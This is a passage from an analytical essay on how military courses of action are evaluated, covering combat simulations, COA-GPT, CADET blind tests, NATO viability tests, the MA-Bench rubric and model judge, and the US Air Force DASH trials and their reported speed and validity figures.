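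At about the same time, Davis and Blumenthal called the Defense Department's approach to developing and using combat models "fatally flawed" in *The Base of Sand Problem*, a white paper they first circulated as a draft in 1990. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) found that many of the questions from that debate were still unaddressed twenty-five years later.

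Simulations probably model shooting better than they model command and control, which covers decisions about who reports to whom, who waits for what and who may change the schedule. A plan consists largely of such decisions. NATO (2002), in its *Code of Best Practice for C2 Assessment*, judged modelling them to be more uncertain than analysing weapons, because it deals with people under stress and because analysts poorly understand how the various influences combine. Many studies had avoided the difficulty by assuming perfect command and control, so in their models an order that no battalion could follow would work as well as a clear one.

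### COA-GPT: plans scored in a video game

The first well-known test of a language model's ability to write courses of action used a much simpler simulation than Janus. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave a mission, a description of the terrain and extracts from military doctrine to versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The program wrote a plan within seconds, with one command for each unit. They then ran the plan in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, where fictional vehicles stood in for Abrams tanks and mechanised infantry.

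Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and for each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit lost and for each retreat over a bridge. Goecks and Waytowich also counted casualties on both sides separately.

Given only the text description, COA-GPT scored higher on average than the earlier programs that had learned the scenario by trial and error, one of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles. After two rounds of human advice, its best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's average score. Its plans also lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this was because COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start, while the human and the other programs could keep giving orders throughout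 the battle. This difference put COA-GPT at a disadvantage, and it meant that the test compared a fixed plan to continuous control rather than to another plan.

The experiment showed that a general language model could turn a written mission into orders that a game could execute, and that these orders worked reasonably well in one scenario. That was a real result in 2024, but it was much weaker evidence that the plans were good, partly because of how the game was scored. If every unit crosses the river once, a plan that destroys all 17 enemy units and loses 10 of its own scores 160 + 170 − 100 = 230 points. A plan that destroys 7 and loses none also scores 160 + 70 = 230, though a commander would not regard the two as equal. The published list of rewards also includes nothing for seizing the objective, which was the point of the mission.

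The enemy was easy to plan against. Its ground units drove to fixed positions at the crossings and fired at whatever came within range, while its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. COA-GPT also received the type and coordinates of every enemy unit, so its plans did not depend on estimates of where a reserve might be.

Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans per version and ran each one ten times. The game is mostly deterministic, so the same plan tends to produce much the same battle, and most of the variation came from differences between the five plans. The 50 trials of each version were therefore not 50 independent tests. The human advice was also fixed in advance and included tactical ideas, such as sending both friendly aircraft against the enemy's. The improvement after that advice shows that the program could follow good instructions, but some of the credit belongs to whoever wrote them.

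Goecks and Waytowich left a more realistic enemy for later work. Newer systems have explored far more alternatives but have not fully solved the problem of simulating a realistic enemy. In *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025) at the Swedish Defence Research Agency describe a program that places up to 16 platoons among 14 locations on a peninsula north of Stockholm. If all 16 platoons are different, there are 14¹⁶ possible placements, or about two billion billion. The program simulates 256 varied placements, then repeatedly alters and recombines the better ones. With ten platoons, it needs to simulate only about 4,500 placements.

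The program also lets a plan change during the battle. When the defenders win a fight, it tries many new positions for the surviving platoons and continues with whichever gives the best result. COA-GPT's units, by contrast, kept their first orders to the end. But the program takes its loss figures from US Army planning tables and ignores terrain and weather. The attackers in the Swedish scenario also follow fixed routes however the battle goes. AdvPlan-Bench makes the opponent search for a strong reply, although its scoring prevents that reply from exploiting a particular plan's weakness.

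Simulating thousands of plans and choosing the one that scores best in the model brings a further risk, because the search will favour any plan that benefits from the model's mistakes. If the loss tables underestimate platoon losses at a certain crossroads, the search will favour plans that put platoons there.

### What a simulation is good for

Simulation is still useful, since a staff without a simulation has to imagine what each plan would do. In a simulation, an analyst can see both terms of Y(A) − Y(B) by running plan A, restoring every unit to its starting place, and running plan B with the same weather and the same luck. An army can also simulate hundreds of comparable operations, which it will never get from war. More runs reduce the error that comes from luck, but a model wrongly biased towards plan A by 15 percentage points will be just as biased after a million runs.

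A simulation can also rank plans under assumptions that everyone can read. Clausewitz's opponents had to argue with his sense of how Schwarzenberg's staff would feel, whereas the US Army's analysts and Biddle disagreed about how much of a dug-in tank shows above the ground. The second kind of disagreement is much better because it shows what someone needs to find out. Where the facts remain unknown, the staff can run the plans under each plausible assumption. If the same plan comes first every time, the commander can prefer it without knowing which of the listed assumptions is right, though an assumption not on the list could still change the ranking.

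Simulations are probably most useful for finding gross failures. The Swedish program severely penalizes any placement in which a platoon runs into the enemy before reaching its position. A planner could easily miss this on a map, and recognizing it as a problem requires no theory of war. COA-GPT's game is easy because every enemy unit is visible and none of them adapts, so a plan that fails in it also deserves suspicion, but passing is much weaker evidence of a plan's quality.

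A plan can also fail in a simulation because the model is wrong. Somebody who believed the casualty forecasts of 1990 might have rejected a campaign in which the Coalition lost 240 lives. An evaluator who finds that a plan fails should therefore trace the failure to something in the plan, as Clausewitz wanted critics to do with lost battles. Some causes are easy to confirm. Before the ground attack of 1991, the Americans had to move two corps and their supplies several hundred kilometres west in 21 days. Christenson and Zirkle write that the column was long enough for one vehicle to pass a fixed point every minute, day and night, for the whole period. That is 30,240 vehicles. If a plan had allowed only 14 days for the same traffic at the same rate, a simulation would have shown 10,080 vehicles still waiting to pass, and the staff could have confirmed that figure with simple arithmetic.

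## What do experts and checklists measure when they grade a plan?

A staff can also ask experienced officers to read and grade a plan, which takes only a few hours and doesn't require a model of combat. Officers were grading computer-made plans this way long before language models existed.

### A blind test of computer-made plans

In about 2002, a team working for the US Army tested CADET, a program that turns a commander's rough concept into a detailed schedule. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes the test. The commander supplies a sketch and a short statement. CADET then uses rules taken from interviews with military planners to work out up to 500 actions, with their timing, routes, fuel, losses and likely enemy reactions. It puts them in a synchronisation matrix, a table with time along the top and functions such as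 manoeuvre and supply down the side.

The team found five brigade attacks from Army exercises for which the staffs' handwritten matrices still existed. People who knew such exercises estimated that each matrix had taken four or five officers three or four hours. CADET produced each of its matrices in less than two minutes. A retired officer then spent about 20 minutes editing each one and changed or deleted no more than 3 percent of the entries.

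Judges who distrust computers might mark a plan down for looking machine-made, so the team prepared two versions of every matrix with the same content. They corrected the spelling and abbreviations in one copy of each staff matrix to make it look computer-made, and added spelling mistakes and inconsistent terms to one copy of each CADET matrix to make it look human-made. Nine judges, all Army or Marine field-grade officers, each received four of the 20 packages at random, never two from the same scenario. Nobody told them where the plans came from. They graded each plan from 1 to 10 for correctness and feasibility, and again for completeness and thoroughness, where 5 meant typical Army quality. They also graded how the plan compared with current practice.

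The staffs' plans averaged 4.4 and CADET's 4.2, with a standard deviation of about 2. Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET works much faster "without loss of quality", but the test is too small to rule out a loss. Nine judges each graded four packages, which gives 36 gradings, or about 18 for each side. If the gradings were independent, the 95 percent range for the true difference runs from about 1.5 points in the staffs' favour to about 1.1 in CADET's. A very large gap is therefore unlikely, but CADET's plans could have been a full point worse.

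The published averages also allow a rough estimate of how much appearance mattered. The staff plans averaged 3.9 in their original style and 4.4 overall, so the tidied copies must have averaged about 4.9. By the same calculation, the CADET plans with added mistakes averaged about 4.0.

| | Looks machine-made | Looks human-made | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff plans | about 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| CADET plans | 4.4 | about 4.0 | 4.2 |

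Tidying the spelling seems to have raised the staff plans' scores by a whole point, five times the gap between the staff and computer plans. Each cell had only about nine gradings, so this may be luck. But both kinds of plan scored higher in the neater version, and a language model's draft is nearly always neat.

Some judges strongly disliked the size and detail of CADET's matrices. Their comments suggest they believed staff officers had wasted hours on needless detail, so they were grading the work they imagined behind the plan as well as the plan itself. They had a point about the reader's time, though, because CADET's users also had trouble navigating the matrices.

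The staff's and the program's versions of each plan started from the same commander's concept. The judges therefore compared how each had filled in the details and did not grade the choice of where and how to attack.

In a related experiment, described in *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002), officers used CADET themselves. Eight officers split into two groups of four, one planning by hand and the other with a set of tools that included CADET. The next day the groups swapped roles for a similar scenario. The officers changed only 10 to 15 percent of the entries in the computer's matrix. When the experimenters wargamed the courses of action from both groups, they got roughly the same estimates of losses and time. The experiment had no blind judges, and Rasch and colleagues say they can't claim statistical weight for it. They wrote about the system again in *Incorporating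 AI into military decision making* (2003).

### Doctrine's screening tests

The CADET judges had to decide for themselves what made a plan "correct". Doctrine gives a staff narrower criteria. Under NATO's planning doctrine, *AJP-5*, a staff puts each draft course of action through five viability tests and has to fix or reject any course that fails one. American doctrine has much the same tests but uses "adequate" for suitability and "distinguishable" for exclusivity.

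| Test | Question | Can a reader check it without a forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Is it possible with the time, space and resources likely to be available? | Partly. Distances, road space and fuel are arithmetic, but the enemy can change all three |
| Acceptability | Are the likely gains worth the expected casualties and other costs? | No. It takes a forecast of both, and a view of what the gains are worth |
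| Completeness and compliance | Does it answer who, what, when, where, why and roughly how, and apply allied doctrine appropriately? | Yes |
| Exclusivity | Does it differ enough from the other courses? | Yes, by laying them side by side |
| Suitability | Does it accomplish the mission and follow the planning guidance? | The guidance, yes. The mission, no |

The tests that need no forecast mostly check whether the staff did its work properly. They would reveal a course of action that assigns no one to guard the bridge, or three "alternatives" that are really the same attack. The other tests use words like "likely" and "expected", so a staff member who marks them as passed is making a prediction.

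Several courses of action are supposed to pass the screening, so a pass can't show which of them is best. The invented brigade's two river crossings might both pass all five tests, even though the staff thought one was more likely to succeed. The US Air Force's "viable" scores for machine-made courses of action also appear to be pass rates. After the screening, NATO wants the staff to recommend the course with the highest probability of success within acceptable risks and costs. But it lets the commander choose how to compare the courses, whether in free text, words like "good" and "bad", numbers or a ranking. Wargaming doesn't show which course is best either, since NATO says its results neither validate nor invalidate a course.

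The compliance test can also lower a good plan's score. NATO encourages staffs to look for the least predictable course that is still feasible, and an enemy who reads allied doctrine can more easily predict a plan that follows it. The word "appropriately" allows for an unusual plan, but a hurried grader may find it easier to reward one that follows doctrine.

### MA-Bench: 1,257 questions about ten invented crises

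MA-Bench (Lafuente-Mercado et al., October 2026) replaces an overall grade with a rubric, a long list of small questions that experts wrote in advance. MA-Bench covers only mission analysis, so the models in the test wrote briefs and never proposed a course of action.

Planning experts wrote a packet of ten to twelve documents for each of ten scenarios, all invented crises involving real countries. In one scenario, Gulf Guardian, Russia and China have vetoed a United Nations force to protect Cuban civilians, and the American president has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast. The president also wants plans for regime change, in case he decides on it later. The packets are incomplete on purpose. Some reports are unconfirmed, and some figures from different offices don't match.

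The rubrics have 74 to 170 yes-or-no items per scenario, 1,257 in total. About a third cover facts stated in a single document, such as the no-fly zone. Another third require the writer to combine several facts. The remaining 451 are judgments that appear nowhere in the packet. For example, a brief for Gulf Guardian should point out the tension between protecting civilians now and preparing for regime change, because mixing the two would support the accusation that the United States wanted an excuse to invade.

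Each item carries a weight:

| Kind of item | Number | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important requirement | 484 | +9 |
| Important requirement | 536 | +5 |
| Slightly important requirement | 80 | +2 |
| Detrimental mistake | 82 | −5 |
| Critically detrimental mistake | 75 | −9 |

One critically detrimental mistake is to present an Iranian proxy's responsibility for something as a confirmed fact when the intelligence summary gives it only moderate confidence. The score is

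score = (weight of requirements met − weight of mistakes made) ÷ weight of all requirements

A small rubric might have three requirements worth 9, 5 and 2 points and one possible mistake that deducts 9. A brief that meets the first two requirements and avoids the mistake scores 14 ÷ 16, or 0.875. A brief that meets all three but makes the mistake scores (16 − 9) ÷ 16, or 0.44. A brief that meets none and makes the mistake scores −0.56.

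The formula adds everything up, so credit for good work can cancel the penalty for a disastrous mistake. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues define a critically detrimental mistake as one that partial credit "must not offset", yet meeting a single critically important requirement offsets it exactly. They therefore report the number of mistakes separately, since one mistake may matter more to a commander than its weight suggests. NATO's screen doesn't have this problem because a course of action that fails one test fails altogether.

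Twenty language models wrote at least three briefs for each scenario, with a limit of 3,000 words. The best, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right and a weighted score of 0.57. The weakest got 38 percent and 0.30. Because there were only ten scenarios, each score is uncertain by about ±0.08, so the test can distinguish the best models from the worst but not models ranked next to each other.

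Models were better at repeating what was in the packet than at using it to think ahead. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs met 58 percent of the requirements stated outright in a document, 49 percent of those that combined several facts, and 33 percent of those that needed judgment. They met 72 percent of the requirements about what the force must and must not do, but only 31 percent of those about what the commander would need to find out before deciding.

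Most failures were omissions. A keyword sort of the judge's explanations classed 60 percent of the missed requirements as omissions and less than 2 percent as wrong or unsupported statements, although 28 percent fitted no group. For example, one Gulf Guardian brief by Claude Opus 5 listed the Cuban regime's weaknesses and called for publishing evidence of the killings in separate sections, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. An expert who reads the brief without a checklist may find nothing to object to, which is the best reason for using one.

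Some items are harder to accept as a test of planning. Another requirement in the same scenario was to name the countries that had offered help. Claude's brief cited the paragraph listing them in three places but called them only "willing regional partners", so it failed that requirement. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues reply that a staff would need the names to call the embassies. That may be true, but the staff could also find the names in the cited paragraph.

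The word limit also affects the scores. Removing it raised the average model's score by about 0.10 and moved Claude Opus 5 from third place to first, with 0.70. GPT-6 Astra's briefs tripled in length to about 7,000 words. A rubric like this gives credit for each additional point a brief makes and deducts nothing for length, so a word limit is needed to control how much a commander has to read. The scores also mix a model's willingness to write a brief with its skill at planning. A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 briefs, and the model scored 0.43 with those briefs included and 0.51 with them excluded.

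### Four planners and a model judge

Grading about a thousand briefs against these rubrics takes well over 100,000 verdicts, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used a model judge, a language model that grades other models' output. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-5.6, receives the brief and the rubric, which includes the correct answer to each item and the conditions for passing, but it doesn't receive the packet. Its task is therefore much closer to marking with an answer key than to judging a plan.

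To find out whether it marks as a person would, four planners with credentials in joint military education graded ten briefs on nineteen items each, 190 verdicts in all. The planners' agreement with one another came to a kappa of 0.42. Kappa corrects for the agreement that graders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each fail 60 percent of items. If they graded at random at that rate, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent. If they agree on 72 percent, kappa is (0.72 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.42. So the planners agreed a good deal more often than they would have by chance but still differed on many items, even though the rubric's items were written to have clear answers.

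The four planners split two against two on 26 of the 190 items. If those items have right answers, two planners were wrong each time, so at least 52 of the 760 verdicts they gave were wrong. The number could be higher, because all four planners can be wrong on an item even when they agree.

The planners' disagreement also limits how well anyone can validate the model judge, because even a perfect judge would disagree with some of them. On the 164 verdicts that had a majority, the judge agreed with it 78 percent of the time, a kappa of 0.54. A majority is easier to match than a single person because it smooths out individual slips and leaves out ties, so this kappa isn't directly comparable to the planners' average of 0.43 with each other. A fairer comparison holds out each planner in turn and compares both that planner and the judge with the majority of the other three. The held-out planners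 averaged 0.52 and the judge 0.46, which is within the planners' range but near the bottom.

Agreement was worst on the most serious mistakes. If the recorded grades are taken at face value, the planners' majority found a critically detrimental mistake in 2 of 22 cases, while the judge found one in 10 of the 22, and kappa was 0.21. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the wording, because "passing" one of these items means that the brief contains the mistake, and thirteen of the items were phrased the wrong way round until a later correction. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether the planners or the judge were right. The benchmark's finding that the average brief contains three to five mistakes comes from this judge, so it deserves less trust than the finding about omissions.

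The ranking of the models is more reliable. Each brief is graded on about 126 items, so random errors on single items largely cancel out. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 graded a shared set of briefs, they put the models in nearly the same order as gpt-5.6 did. Model judges often favour their own company's models, but here the effect was at most 0.03. Both judges were more lenient than gpt-5.6, though. Claude Opus 5 gave GPT-6 Astra 0.64 on briefs that gpt-5.6 scored at 0.53. The scores are therefore more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how much of the job a model did.

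### Whether a better score means a better plan

Graders may agree with one another and apply a rubric as its writers intended, even if the rubric rewards the wrong things. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured agreement among graders and compared the judge's use of the rubric with the planners'. They say that experts would still have to rate whole briefs against the packets to show that a higher score means a better mission analysis.

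Their study of the planners could not have answered that question, because the planners, like the judge, saw only the rubric and the brief, not the packet. If an expert misread the intelligence summary when writing a rubric item, all four planners and the judge would mark correct briefs as wrong, and the kappa for that item would still be excellent.

The proposed study would be a clear improvement, but it would link the scores only to experts' opinions of the briefs. A good brief may not lead to a good course of action, and a good course of action may fail against an enemy. Like the wartime pilots' test scores, a mission analysis score could predict the next stage well and combat hardly at all.

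No one knows how a human staff would score, either. The planners graded briefs but didn't write any, because a planning team needs a week or more for each. The best model's 62 percent would be poor if good staffs met 90 percent of the items under the same word limit, but better than the staffs' score if they met 55 percent. A commander deciding whether to use a model needs that comparison more than a ranking of models. The CADET test was small, but it had staff plans for the same operations.

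Three of the benchmark's four authors work at Scale AI, which sells planning software. The company gains if customers accept its test as the standard, particularly if its own products later do well on it. Language models have not done well on the test so far, and the authors have released the packets, rubrics, briefs and every verdict, so sceptics can regrade the whole set. But anyone who regrades with the same rubrics will still be using Scale AI's idea of what a good brief contains. Developers can also use rubrics of this kind to train models, which makes it more important that the rubric items are right.

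### What experts know, and what they may all get wrong

A checklist still depends on expert judgment, because experts decided what to put on it. For many parts of a plan, their judgment is the best evidence available before the operation. An officer who has moved fifty convoys has seen how often the schedule held, and may know that a road on the map floods every March. She can also explain why she dislikes a plan, and the staff can check her reasons.

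Experience teaches less when results are rare or hard to interpret, and hardly anybody has planned fifty river crossings in combat. The same officer's opinion of the invented brigade's traffic schedule is therefore more reliable than her opinion of its 80 percent estimate for the reserve battalion, although she may give both with equal confidence.

Asking more experts helps only if they make different mistakes. If three graders each answer 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, any two of them agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent, of the questions, and their majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90 percent, of the time. If all three instead learned the same wrong answer to one question in five at the same staff college, they agree on everything, for a perfect kappa of 1, but their majority is right only 80 percent of the time, less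 often than that of the graders who disagree more.

Officers share training by design, because units have to understand one another's orders. MA-Bench's planners and rubrics draw on the same American doctrine, and language models have been trained on it too, so a model judge's agreement with the planners isn't independent evidence that they are right. Outside the classroom, people usually discover shared errors only after seeing what happens. In 1990, forecasters of Gulf War casualties strongly agreed that a ground attack would be costly, but every forecast they published proved too high.

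Advice that looks credible can also fail to help the people who receive it. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant built on OpenAI models. Ten people guarded a simulated site against intruders, attacks and false alarms by directing units such as a drone, a patrol boat and a security guard. Each worked with and without the assistant's suggestions, in an easy version with five threats and a hard one with fourteen. Price and colleagues judged the suggestions credible, but found no measurable improvement in how the threats ended or how fast people responded. The assistant distracted its users, especially when they were busy. All ten worked for the company that makes the simulation and none had military experience, so the trial is weak evidence about trained staffs. But it measured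 both how the advice looked and what happened when people had it, which neither the CADET test nor MA-Bench did.

An army that wants to catch shared errors could put people with different training on the panel, such as an officer from an allied navy, a supply specialist, and someone whose job is to play the enemy. Each would write down a grade and the reasons for it before hearing from the others. The panel's kappa would probably fall, but that would not by itself mean the grading had got worse.

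## What do claims of valid and faster AI planning rest on?

Most of the best-known figures about AI planning come from a series of US Air Force trials in Las Vegas rather than from a panel like that, and one comes from a software company's advertising. The figures cover whether a force could carry out an option at all, how fast a tool produced it, and how many other options came with it. None measures how likely a plan is to succeed.

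### The Air Force's sprints

In the Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) trials, teams of programmers, mostly from private companies, build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, the organisers have mapped more than 50 decision points in command and control, and each trial in 2025 dealt with one kind of decision.

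| Trial | What the tools did | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Worked out which actions were possible against a target or other object | Seven times faster than people | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | Under 10 seconds | "On par" with people |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Built courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people |
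| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one | Higher in the second week; no figure |
| DASH, reported September 2026 | Helped a mixed Air Force and Space Force crew | No figure | No figure |

The courses of action in these trials are much smaller than those a staff compares before writing an operation plan. For example, a course of action might route a bomber to its target and add the tankers, reconnaissance and jamming it needs on the way. A high score on such problems is evidence about how well AI can produce the tactical options a crew needs within minutes, but only weak evidence about how well it can plan a campaign.

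### DASH-2: 6,000 answers to 20 problems

The official account of DASH-2 is Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, a release from the 505th Command and Control Wing's public affairs office. The machines answered in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than human-only teams. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Henley describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" but doesn't say how often the people were right.

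A few days after the release, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the trials, was more cautious. He told reporters that the tools generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to generate three, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But he said the tools' options "weren't necessarily completely viable" and a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a tool that picks a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in such checks.

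The general and the press release may both be right, since people also propose things that won't work. Henley reports in the release that, in one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90, which suggests that many of the tools' bad options shared a fault. The higher figure is an estimate, because nobody ran the changed program in the trial.

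Suppose a program combines ten aircraft, six weapons and five launch points to produce 300 options against one target. If one of the weapons can't see through cloud, 50 of the options fail for the same reason, and correcting one rule removes them all. Many of the other 250 differ only in which aircraft takes off, and a staff applying NATO's test of exclusivity would treat those as one course of action.

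The number of options also depends on when someone stops the program. Ten options is about three times as many as three, Henley's figure is 30 times, and 6,000 options an hour is more than 500 times the people's pace of three every 16 minutes. These ratios could all be accurate, but none is a fixed property of the tool.

Extra options have some value. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, argues that a crew that has explored many courses of action keeps its choices open as the situation changes. If the enemy destroys a tanker, for example, it helps to have a ready option that doesn't need one. This requires a few options that depend on different things and a way to choose among them, rather than 300 options per problem.

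Checking also takes up much of the time that the tools save. Breaking Defense calculates from General Claude's figures that the machines were about 400 times faster per option. Suppose an officer needs 30 seconds to check each machine-made option, and that people check their own as they write them. The ten machine-made options then take 308 seconds instead of eight. That is about 31 seconds each, compared with 320 for each human option, so the machines are still about ten times faster, which is a large advantage. If each check takes two minutes, they are less than three times faster, and spotting a mismatch between a sensor and the weather could easily take that long.

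### DASH-3: 97 percent against 48

The most quoted figures appeared in January 2026 in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, where Ohlund told Henley that machines had generated courses of action in under a minute and that the best machine's solutions showed "97% viability and tactical validity". People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options counted as viable and valid.

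These figures compare the best tool with typical human performance. Seven teams brought tools, and Henley gives no scores for the other six. Picking the best of several tools raises the score even when they are all equally good. If seven tools each produce 30 options, and each option has an 80 percent chance of being valid, the highest-scoring tool will score about 89 percent on average. A gain of about nine points from luck can't explain a gap of 49 points, but it is a reason to ask for the other scores. A fairer comparison would be between the best tool and the best crew, or between the average tool and the average crew.

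In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund said that people and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Ohlund added that the company behind the 97 percent figure had reformatted all of this, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the narrative passages so that its program could use them.

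If that sort of preparation counts as planning time, the tool's advantage depends on how often a crew uses it. Ten hours of preparation, for example, would add 30 minutes to each problem if the crew used the tool on 20 problems, which is longer than the 19 minutes people needed for an option. Over 200 problems, it would add only three minutes to each. A headquarters that keeps its data in good order could do this work before a crisis, but it would still have to prepare the new information that came in during the crisis.

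Ohlund said the organisers had deliberately taken the human participants outside their normal training and given them an hour to solve problems that spanned air, space, sea and cyberspace. One task was to protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Most participants knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. So the 48 percent figure does not measure how well an experienced staff does its own job.

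Some of these handicaps are realistic, though. Tired people do face unfamiliar problems in war, and the data were new to the machines as well. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, while the best tools retained all of it. A tool that retains every missile's range is useful for that reason, even if a specialist with time to work undisturbed would have scored higher than 48 percent.

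The trial's simulation could not fully represent weather, so people inserted it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the laboratory, told SIGNAL Media that weather was a key focus of DASH-3, but Ohlund told Henley that it wasn't a primary one. Announcing that an airfield has closed gives the tool the effect of the weather. It doesn't test whether the tool can identify, without being told, that cloud will blind an infrared weapon, which was the problem General Claude raised about DASH-2.

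Generating courses of action is also just one of 13 steps toward an executable plan in the Air Force's model. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

### How someone arrived at the 97 percent

Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force evaluated the options, but Henley's release doesn't explain how. To repeat the scoring, a reader would need to know what made an option invalid, how many options each side submitted, who judged them, and whether the judges knew which options came from a machine. The last point could matter a good deal, because officers in the CADET test seem to have given higher grades to plans that looked machine-made.

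Richards and Arrington take "viable and tactically valid" to mean, roughly, that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the forces available. If that's right, the scorers had something close to an answer key. They could check whether a proposed route exceeded the aircraft's range given in the briefing. The spreadsheets also listed each weapon's probability of defeating a given target. A judge can check an option against such a table without guessing how the battle will go, and two judges should usually agree.

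The check establishes that an option is consistent with the planners' data, but the table may be wrong. If it lists a jammer as working 80 percent of the time and the enemy has since changed his radar, an option that relies on the jammer will pass the check and fail in use.

### What feasibility is worth

Take the two percentages at face value and suppose that an infeasible option always fails. Then

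chance of success = chance that the option is feasible × chance that a feasible option succeeds

Suppose feasible options succeed 60 percent of the time, whoever writes them. An option from the best tool then succeeds 58 percent of the time (0.97 × 0.6) and one from a crew 29 percent (0.48 × 0.6), so having fewer infeasible options doubles the chance of success. But if the tool's feasible options succeed only 30 percent of the time, perhaps because the enemy finds them easy to predict, its overall chance falls to 29 percent (0.97 × 0.3), the same as the crew's. The validity scores measure only how often options are feasible, and a commander also needs to know how often feasible options succeed.

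A feasible plan can still lose. A bomber may have enough fuel, meet its tanker on time and carry the right weapon, but fly over a missile battery its planners didn't know about. Both of the invented brigade's river crossings were feasible, but the one it chose failed.

The calculation also exaggerates the gain because it assumes that crews go ahead with infeasible options. Usually somebody notices a mistake, such as a tanker in the wrong place, before take-off. If a crew produces three options, as people did in DASH-2, and each independently has a 48 percent chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.52³, or 86 percent. Finding the viable one takes the crew time, and that time may be most of what the machine saves.

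Defenders of these tools can make their case without claiming that feasible plans win. Richards and Arrington acknowledge the reformatted data and the short trial, and conclude that once someone has prepared a problem, machines can weigh competing constraints and quickly produce usable options. That would be a real gain even if the true figure were 85 percent. If a program rules out every route that runs short of fuel, the officers can spend their hour on what the enemy might do, which a spreadsheet can't predict.

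The reply is persuasive for constraints that a program has data on. The remaining mistakes can also become harder to find, because an officer who has seen 30 sound options in a row may read the next one less carefully. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, told Henley that some of the machines' outputs were "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good starting point. She was describing how nearly finished those outputs seemed to her, so her figure isn't comparable with Ohlund's 97 percent, which was the share of options that passed a test.

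### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force chained the three kinds of tool together in a two-week trial called MASH, the "multi-decision" version of DASH. In Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia says that one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could complete five or six in the same time. That works out at roughly ten minutes each.

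By then the team also had another week of practice, and the developers sitting behind the operators had changed the tools to suit them. The comparison can't separate these effects from the benefit of having a tool at all. Half the crews could have started with the tools and then worked by hand, much as the officers in the CADET experiment of 2002 swapped roles on the second day.

Elizabeth Frost, who led MASH for the Air Force Research Laboratory, reported a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of the courses of action in the second week, but Henley publishes no quality scores. The operators served as "expert evaluators" of the tools' decision logic while also using the tools and advising the developers. Combining these roles is a sensible way to improve software quickly, but people who helped shape a tool are poorly placed to judge it independently.

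In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that the analysis was not finished. He said that early trends, like the previous trials, showed much faster decisions, and that the tools could substantially increase the number of viable options.

The next DASH followed a better procedure. Henley says in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, a September 2026 release, that software from the research laboratory assessed baseline runs and runs with the companies' tools as they happened. This showed the teams "process execution metrics" for each trial. The baseline runs provide the comparison that Finney had told SIGNAL Media was necessary to know whether a new capability helps. The release doesn't report how the runs compared on speed or validity.

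Ohlund also said the trials were moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" to problems in which people must weigh trade-offs and decide "when there is no perfect answer". That would make the trials more like real planning and harder to score. Judges could still mark an option down for running out of fuel. But if two options have enough fuel and one risks more aircraft to save time, the judges would need another way to decide which is better.

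### Thunderforge and the 36 percent

Thunderforge is closer to the planning that a large headquarters does. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced that Scale AI had won a prototype contract for Thunderforge, as DefenseScoop (2025) reported. The system combines Scale AI's software agents with products from Anduril and Microsoft, and its planned first users were the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

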